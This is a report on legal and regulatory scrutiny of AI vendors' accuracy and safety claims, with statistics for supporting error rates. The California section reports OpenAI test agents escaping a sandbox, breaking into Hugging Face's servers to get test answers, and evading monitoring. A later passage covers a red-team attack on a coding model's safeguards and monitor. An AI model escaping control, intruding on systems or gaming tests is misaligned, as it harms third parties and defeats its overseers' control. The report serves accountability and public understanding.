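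The objection to the press release is partly fair, since agreeing to a settlement does not establish that a product is unsafe. However, the agreement does partly concern safety, because it requires Pieces to tell customers about risks to patients. The lack of a common scale for severity is a real difficulty, and clinicians often disagree even when they use the same scale. Because hospitals have no standard definition of "severe" to look up, a vendor needs to publish its own next to the figure.

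The two sides settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the state. For five years, Pieces must do the following:

- When it advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can use an independent auditor, in which case its advertising must match the auditor's findings.
- It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products.
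- It must give customers documentation on the types of data and models behind the product, its intended uses, and its "known or reasonably knowable" limitations and risks to patients and healthcare providers. The documentation must also cover misuses that make inaccurate output or harm more likely.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement imposes none, as Privacy World (2024) notes. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that a five-year limit was unusual and that the state could end the agreement after one year if the company asked.

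The discharge tool's vendor would do better to take both options for advertised metrics, publishing the definition and having an auditor check the figure. A published definition lets a hospital judge whether the metric is relevant, but the vendor may still have measured it badly. An auditor can check the measurement, but a hospital that sees only the audited figure may not know which errors it includes.

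A hospital cannot tell from the settlement whether the advertised rate was accurate, and it would be unwise to rely on other hospitals' confidence in the company. About a week before the settlement, Pieces announced $25 million in new funding, with two health systems as prominent investors. Their investment suggests that they saw promise in the company, but it does not measure error rates.

### Workado and the evidence for a claim

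Workado advertised its AI Content Detector, a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, as 98% accurate. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. At that rate, it would misclassify about 470 of every 1,000 such texts, compared with 20 at the advertised rate and about 500 by coin toss.

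Workado claimed that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing effectively. The 98% figure might have been roughly right for academic papers and still have misled customers who wanted to check other kinds of text. The discharge tool's vendor would make the same mistake if it measured errors in letters about routine surgery and advertised the result to psychiatric wards.

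The FTC issued its complaint and a proposed settlement in April 2025. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the complaint, which requires only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. They voted 3–0 again later that year to make the order final, after a consultation that drew two comments. Because Workado settled, no tribunal examined the 53% figure or heard a defence of the 98% figure.

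The FTC's final order allows Workado to make claims about how well any AI content detection product works only if the claims are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The order has the force of law, and each violation may cost up to $53,088.

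The legal term for the evidence requirement is substantiation, and a company must have the evidence when it makes the claim. Suppose the discharge tool's vendor advertises in March that 99% of its letters state allergies correctly, but runs its first test in April. Even if the test shows 99.4% accuracy, the March claim was unsubstantiated. The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. An authority that relies on lack of substantiation does not have to prove how accurate the product actually is.

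Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. A vendor would need much stronger evidence for a claim about allergies than for a claim that the tool saves typing, because a false claim about allergies could contribute to a death. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as a clinical trial, the company must have at least that evidence.

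In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC proposed a policy statement on suppressed accuracy in July 2026. Ordinary hallucinations are a different problem, because nobody has deliberately altered a truthful answer. A policy statement cannot change the underlying law, so a vendor that advertises an error rate would still need evidence for it.

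### Three states' suits against OpenAI

The 2026 suits concern a much larger company, the developer of ChatGPT. The states mostly challenge general assurances, which are harder to check against evidence than a claimed error rate.

| State and filing date | Statements it calls misleading | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | ChatGPT is safe, trustworthy and reliable | ChatGPT is unreliable and has harmed users, and its advertisements do not mention hallucination |
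| Arizona, 14 October | ChatGPT is safe and has had adequate safety testing | OpenAI undermined safety for profit, although the risks were foreseeable |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI tests experimental models in secure environments and monitors them closely | AI agents escaped from a test, and OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs |

These are all allegations. Florida says it has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but alleges everything else on "information and belief", which means it believes these facts based on the information it has and would still have to prove them. California makes all its allegations on information and belief.

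### Florida and the reliability of ChatGPT

Florida opens its 83-page complaint against OpenAI by quoting the company's page for parents, "Built with safety in mind", and replying "Not so", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnoses a fault in a machine and gives advice on managing one's health. Altman had promoted one version of ChatGPT as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida objects that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or hallucinate. OpenAI has for years displayed a warning in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes, so a court may have to decide whether that makes up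 for the missing warning in the advertisements.

US courts often treat vague praise as "puffery", or sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and OpenAI could argue that "built with safety in mind" is puffery. Florida could answer that parents do rely on such a phrase when it appears on a page about parental controls. A court could more easily check OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance on realistic data science tasks "by a significant margin", because that claim must be based on a test.

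Florida accuses a company of misleading people about accuracy, but the state's own evidence of unreliability overstates an error rate. Florida cites the BBC's international study of AI assistants to claim that around 45% of inquiries about world events produce errors and misrepresent the news. That figure covers four products and includes every kind of significant problem, such as missing sources. Only 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems.

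The complaint also quotes bizarre statements from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, including a conspiracy theory about school shootings. These quotes show that ChatGPT has produced such output, but not how often.

Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare its marketing and distribution a public nuisance, according to EPIC. It also wants to bar the company from collecting children's data without parental consent. On the day of the filing, OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Fortune (2026) reported.

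### Arizona and the adequacy of safety testing

Arizona and six other states sued OpenAI on the same day. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* says in its headline that the alleged deception was about ChatGPT's safety. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states jointly argue OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities.

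OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. The Associated Press notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

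The court will therefore need to match each statement with the version on sale when OpenAI made it. It cannot use failures from the spring to show that a claim about the August version is false, or improvements made in August to support what OpenAI told parents in the spring.

"Adequate" testing is also hard to define. A company could run thousands of tests on single questions and miss a chatbot's effect on a teenager who talks to it every night for months. It could truthfully say that it tests for safety, but parents might assume the tests covered how their child uses the product.

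### California and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. AI agents running on these models escaped the sandbox and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

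California alleges that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts these events with OpenAI's assurances. California says the company repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models, failed to follow its own policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face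 told it days later.

California probably has a stronger case on monitoring than on the sandbox. A carefully built sandbox can fail because of an unknown flaw, but it is harder to explain how hundreds of agents could attack another company for days unnoticed under close monitoring. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the introduction to the complaint mostly paraphrases. A promise to monitor models in public use, for example, would not necessarily cover experimental ones.

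OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap looks bad for OpenAI, but how much it matters depends on what counts as an incident. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, or one published incident may correspond to several in the internal count. California complains that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents, so the state may not know what explains the gap.

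OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers' data, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that no company's customer data was involved.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it also says that since July it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. The new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring.

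Anthropic's similar incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread. That is relevant to whether the state is treating companies evenly, but not to whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. The later safeguards reduce the risk of another incident, but they don't make those assurances more accurate.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. One thousand violations by each defendant would mean $5 million in penalties, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders about its conduct may matter more.

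### Why five cases say little about other vendors

Authorities don't choose whom to investigate at random. They may act on a complaint, a news story or a claim that looks easy to disprove. Suppose 1,000 vendors advertise an accuracy figure and authorities act against five. The other 995 may have good evidence, or nobody may have asked them for it. The five cases therefore don't show how common exaggerated claims are, and a vendor cannot cite the absence of a case against it as evidence that its figures are sound.

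A company may also settle for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case, such as the cost of litigation, and a court may then never rule on the disputed claim. Even very large cases can end without a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' use of social media.

Both sides also have reasons to describe a settlement favourably. Texas emphasised the danger to hospitals, while Pieces presented the agreement as showing leadership and transparency. A hospital considering the product would learn more from the settlement's terms than from either description, and could ask Pieces for the definitions and documentation those terms require.

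### Risks a company could have known about

The Pieces agreement covers risks that are "known or reasonably knowable", so the company must disclose risks it could reasonably have found as well as those it knows about. If the agreement covered only known risks, the company could shorten its list of disclosures by not testing.

The agreement binds only Pieces, but Article 9 of the EU's AI Act similarly covers risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, and California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". None of these phrases specifies which tests a company must run. The sensible factors to consider are probably how severe the harm would be, how much a test would cost, what researchers have found in similar products, and what customers have already reported.

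Suppose the discharge tool's vendor decided not to test whether drafts misstate allergies, even though published studies had found such errors in similar tools. A clinician could check 300 drafts for patients with known allergies in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each. If the tool misstated 1% of allergies, the test would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A vendor whose tool drafts 200,000 letters a year could hardly argue that this was too much work. The risk was therefore reasonably knowable, although the vendor had never seen an example.

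If the tool confused two drugs in only one letter in 100,000, the same test would have a 0.3% chance of finding the error. The vendor could fairly say that it had no practical way of knowing about the problem before launch, unless the hazard was obvious from the design or from other products. But once a family doctor reported the confusion, the vendor would know about it and would have to add it to the customer documentation.

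A company that has not looked for a hazard should also avoid saying that it "knows of no problems". The statement may be literally true, but most readers would assume that somebody had checked. The vendor could instead tell hospitals that it has not tested version 3.2 on allergies recorded only in free-text notes, and that clinicians should check those notes before signing. The warning would not excuse a vendor that could easily have run the test, but it would give clinicians something to act on.

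Testing creates evidence that an authority can use, so some lawyers might advise against it. California's suit relies on the number of incidents that OpenAI itself acknowledged, which hurts the company mainly because it is much higher than the number it had published. But California also accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its models, and a company that had not counted its incidents would have little defence against that accusation.

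Hindsight is a more serious problem, because almost any hazard can look knowable after someone has been hurt. A dated hazard log offers some protection. If the vendor recorded in March that it had considered a mix-up between the two drugs, judged it very unlikely and postponed the test for stated reasons, an investigator could assess that decision based on what the vendor knew at the time. Without the log, the vendor would have to reconstruct its reasoning after the accident, when it has an obvious interest in making the decision look reasonable.

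## What organisations disclose and how readers understand it

Hospitals and patients will rarely see the vendor's hazard log, so they depend on what the vendor publishes, which the vendor mostly decides. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set minimum disclosure requirements for some companies, but the two laws address very different hazards.

### Instructions for use in the EU

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the required contents. For the discharge tool, if it counted as high-risk, they would include:

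- what the tool is for
- the accuracy the hospital can expect, how the vendor measured it, and what is known or likely to reduce it, such as scanned charts
- the same information about robustness and cybersecurity
- circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse
- when appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups of patients
- the measures that let people oversee it

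According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions must also declare the level of accuracy and the metric. Neither article specifies a metric or a minimum level. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank's paper on these two articles, describes the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty because the same provisions cover many techniques and uses.

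The vendor could therefore declare 98.5% accuracy per sentence. This gives both an accuracy level and a metric, so it might satisfy Article 15. It fits Article 13 less well, because that article requires the instructions to be relevant and comprehensible to the hospital.

These articles require the provider to inform the hospital, not the patient or the family doctor. They will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

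### Frontier developers in California

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The table summarises the law's main duties, based on the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA's online collection of AI laws.

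| | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, review it every year and comply with it |
| Transparency report for each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Also summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Also banned if they concern compliance with the framework |
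| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer can put the required information in a system card instead of a separate report. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A misstated allergy would not meet this definition, even if it killed a patient. A hospital would learn nothing about hallucinations in discharge letters if the tool's vendor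 advertised that its underlying model "complies with SB 53".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

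### What audits of disclosures find

The best-known audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that build foundation models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, the model's properties and risks, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected information on the other six.

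The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published safety evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good test result is due to that overlap.

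The average had been 58 the year before. It may have fallen partly because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

A company can earn a high score by answering many questions, even if the answers are unfavourable. Suppose one vendor reports that its tool misstates an allergy in 1 of every 50 letters and explains how it measured this, while another has a rate of 1 in 5,000 and publishes nothing. The first would score higher on an index of this kind. Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

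System cards are even scarcer for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. A company may have run tests without publishing the results, so these counts don't show how much testing was done.

Summaries of risk can mislead even when the information behind them is sound. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) proposes a standard disclosure with a table that shows which of nine risks apply to a product and gives a green tick to those the developer has mitigated. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for managing such risks. The tick means the developer has done more about a risk than if it had trained the model only for performance, but a hurried buyer could easily read it as "this risk is low". Sherman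 and Eisenberg acknowledge a related problem, that counting risks gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one.

Even a detailed disclosure can be easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model and the monitor that looks for dangerous cybersecurity content. In about ten hours, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed an attack that got around the safeguards and scored "0.778 pass@200". This means the attack worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests when the testers had 200 attempts at each, but someone new to the field might think the safeguards passed 78% of the time. The card also reports that only 24.1% of the monitor's flags on the model's replies were correct, but OpenAI chose difficult test examples, so the figure doesn't measure how often flags are correct in everyday use.

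### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same card led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as its first to reach "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards each level requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that High capability required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Under SB 53, OpenAI could face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

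OpenAI denied any violation. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Such a model could plausibly carry out a plan to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts agreed.

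*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two replies from the critics. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

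*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from 2025, gives some support to both sides. Written long before anyone had a stake in this release, it interprets the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour for High cyber capability when a company uses the model widely internally. This is close to the Midas Project's reading, but the commentary qualifies it with "probably", which suggests that the wording was unclear.

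OpenAI's weakest point is probably its evidence on autonomy. OpenAI says in its card that it has no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. So by its own account, it decided to leave out the safeguards based on a measurement it considered inadequate. But OpenAI disclosed this itself, and its critics would have had much less information without the card.

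SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. Good faith might therefore protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but to show that it had complied, OpenAI would need to convince a court that its reading of the framework was right.

No court has settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, but according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the formal investigation concerned the Hugging Face incident.

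A second allegation that month was easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. One of the four risks is loss of control, which the Midas Project says OpenAI's older framework does not assess. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied, that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer one explained how its practices met the regulations.

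That reply doesn't make clear whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them. If it assigned them, its transparency reports may have been incomplete, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results. If it never did, it may not have followed its framework.

A company that watches this dispute might decide to promise less. A "We assess serious risks as appropriate" statement is almost impossible to violate, but it is also almost useless to a reader. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks should be. The discharge tool's vendor faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. If it publishes that it tests every release on 500 letters, it has to do so even for an urgent fix, or state the exception in advance.

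### How people judge a model's accuracy

Regulators and watchdogs read organisations' disclosures closely. Most people judge an AI system by its answers, which can give a false impression of its accuracy.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed online participants multiple-choice and short-answer questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, derived from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

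They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own, and the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can be well calibrated on average without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and someone gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct, their average confidence matches the accuracy but doesn't help them decide which 30 to reject.

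Participants overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

The models are old, and the participants were not professionals judging work in their own field, so the size of the effect may differ for clinicians. The effect of length is still a reason for caution with the discharge tool. A letter with three sentences of reasoning for stopping a drug may look better supported than a letter with one, even if both are wrong.

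The wording of uncertainty also affects how people respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

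Expressions of confidence or doubt help users only if they match how likely the answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted. When models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. If a model's expressed confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, users would learn to trust the wrong outputs.

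### Warnings

Adding a general warning takes less work than rewording every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested such a warning and two other measures: highlighting the parts of an answer where the model's uncertainty was higher, and giving advice without the final answer. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance exam or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again.

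The measures made participants less likely to follow wrong advice. But they generally did not make participants better at deciding when to follow advice, which also requires accepting advice that is right. In some cases, participants became more confident after making the wrong choice.

For Florida's case against OpenAI, this suggests that ChatGPT's notice about mistakes may lower users' trust in its answers generally without showing them which ones to doubt. The experiment doesn't show how such a notice affects people who have already seen it many times.

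### Words, percentages and counts

Companies often describe errors as "rare", and readers differ widely about what that means. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) describes a study of 120 patients who read about a medicine's side effects. Some read that pancreatitis was "rare", and others that it affected 0.04% of people. On average, the first group put the chance of getting it at 18% and the second at 2.1%. For constipation, the average estimate was 34% among patients who read that it was "common" and 8% among those who read that it affected 2.5% of people.

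Both groups overestimated, but the group given words did so by much more. A vendor that writes "rare" to reassure patients may alarm them. A hospital manager could make the opposite mistake and assume that "rare" means one letter in a million.

The same risk can seem larger when stated as a count than as a percentage. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read how many of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those who read the same risk as a percentage.

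Large counts can even make the smaller of two risks seem greater. *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) reports that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A vendor could mislead readers with accurate figures by reporting its own errors per 100 letters and a competitor's per 10,000.

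Counts have a clear advantage over percentages when readers must combine several figures. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 physicians how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The physicians reached the right answer in 10% of cases when given percentages and in 46% when given counts of people.

The discharge tool's allergy check poses the same kind of problem. If it also blocked 1% of correct drafts, it would stop about 2,000 of them a year along with 180 wrong ones, so only about one in 12 blocked drafts would be wrong. A clinician who had seen only the percentages might expect most blocked drafts to be wrong, and start to override the check on finding that most are correct.

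### True statements that leave false beliefs

Readers can draw false conclusions from true statements. Suppose the vendor's brochure truthfully says that version 3.2 stated allergies correctly in 99.9% of test drafts and that a clinician reviews every letter. A hospital manager might conclude that the clinicians catch the remaining 0.1%, although that is 200 drafts a year and nobody has measured how many they catch. A patient might think that 99.9% of letters are entirely correct.

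OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex carries a similar danger. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "completed our full testing and governance process". That may well be accurate, but many readers would assume that a full process included a reliable test of autonomy, the ability in dispute. The spokesperson did mention "proxy evaluations", but readers would realise that no such test existed only if they knew what a proxy is or found the relevant passage deep in the system card.

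SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones, so a frontier developer can't defend a statement merely by showing that it is literally true. The developer can argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this would be harder if it had already seen readers misunderstand the statement.

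## Turning evaluation results into accurate public statements

A vendor can find out how readers will understand a statement before publishing it, while it is still easy to correct. Suppose the discharge tool's vendor has finished its tests, and someone in marketing has drafted the line "98.5% accurate, and a clinician checks every letter".

### From a draft claim to a supported one

The vendor could check the line in six steps:

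1. Write the claim exactly as it will appear, with the heading, picture or footnote around it.
2. List what it implies to its reader. A few hospital managers and nurses can explain in their own words what they take it to mean.
3. Attach evidence to each implication. This means a dated result for a named version, not a plan to run a test.
4. Narrow or drop whatever lacks support.
5. Have someone independent check the result. This person needs the raw data and no stake in sales, and should look for a reasonable reading that is false.
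6. Set the date or the change that voids the claim.

US advertising law also covers implied claims. The FTC's *Dietary Supplements*, an older guide, tells advertisers to start by identifying every express and implied claim. The FTC (1984) expects companies to know the reasonable interpretations of their advertisements and to have evidence for them in advance, though not for outlandish interpretations. According to the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception*, leaving out information can also be deceptive if readers need it to avoid being misled.

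For the marketing line, steps 2 to 4 might produce this:

| What a manager may take it to mean | What the vendor has | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% of drafts contain no unsupported statement | A test in which 45 of 3,000 drafts had at least one | It stays, with the counts |
| 98.5% of drafts have nothing wrong with them | The same test, in which 210 drafts left out something important | "Accurate" goes, and both figures appear |
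| The tool will do as well in this hospital | Drafts from adult wards in four hospitals | The vendor limits it to similar wards |
| Clinicians catch the other 1.5% | Nothing | It goes, unless the vendor tests clinicians with planted errors |

### How far a measured rate could be off

The test found an unsupported statement in 45 of 3,000 drafts, which is 1.5%. A different random sample of 3,000 would probably have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One good method is the Wilson interval:

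(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of drafts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.1% to 2.0%. At 200,000 drafts a year, the best estimate is that 3,000 would contain an unsupported statement, with a plausible range of about 2,200 to 4,000.

The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here, but it is unreliable for small tests and rare errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, with 100 questions, such 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the tool were perfect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also finds the simple formula inaccurate, and finds Wilson and two other methods reasonable.

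Intervals also help prevent false claims that one system is better than another. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. If version 3.3 of the discharge tool had unsupported statements in 38 of 3,000 drafts, the vendor could not yet advertise an improvement on the earlier 45, because a difference this small often arises by chance.

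The interval accounts only for sampling error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on the tested questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, which is less certain. Hospitals care about the second because the drafts they receive will be new. Reviewers' mistakes can matter as much as sampling error. If reviewers noticed only 80% of the unsupported statements, and each affected draft had one, the true count would be about 56 of the 3,000 test drafts, or 1.9%.

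### When a test finds no severe errors

Suppose that none of the 3,000 drafts contained a severe error, which the vendor defines as one likely to cause death or lasting injury if nobody corrects it. The true rate may still be above zero. To find how high it could be, let p be the true rate. One draft is free of severe errors with probability 1 − p, and all n drafts are free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

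(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 drafts without a severe error put the upper bound on the error rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That is consistent with up to 200 severe errors a year in 200,000 drafts, though the actual number may be lower. If the vendor had tested only 300 drafts and found no severe errors, the upper bound for the same tool would have been 2,000 a year.

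Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators rely on it for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is safe because no harm appeared in a trial, and suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

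A vendor can also use the rule in reverse to find how many clean drafts it needs to support a claim. If severe errors occur at a rate of p and reviewers catch only 80% of them, reviewers see errors at a rate of 0.8p, so the number of drafts needed rises from 3/p to 3/(0.8p).

| Claimed rate of severe errors | Clean drafts needed if reviewers catch all | If they catch 80% | Reading time for the larger test, at ten minutes a draft |
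|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 63 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 625 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 6,250 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 375,000 | 62,500 hours |

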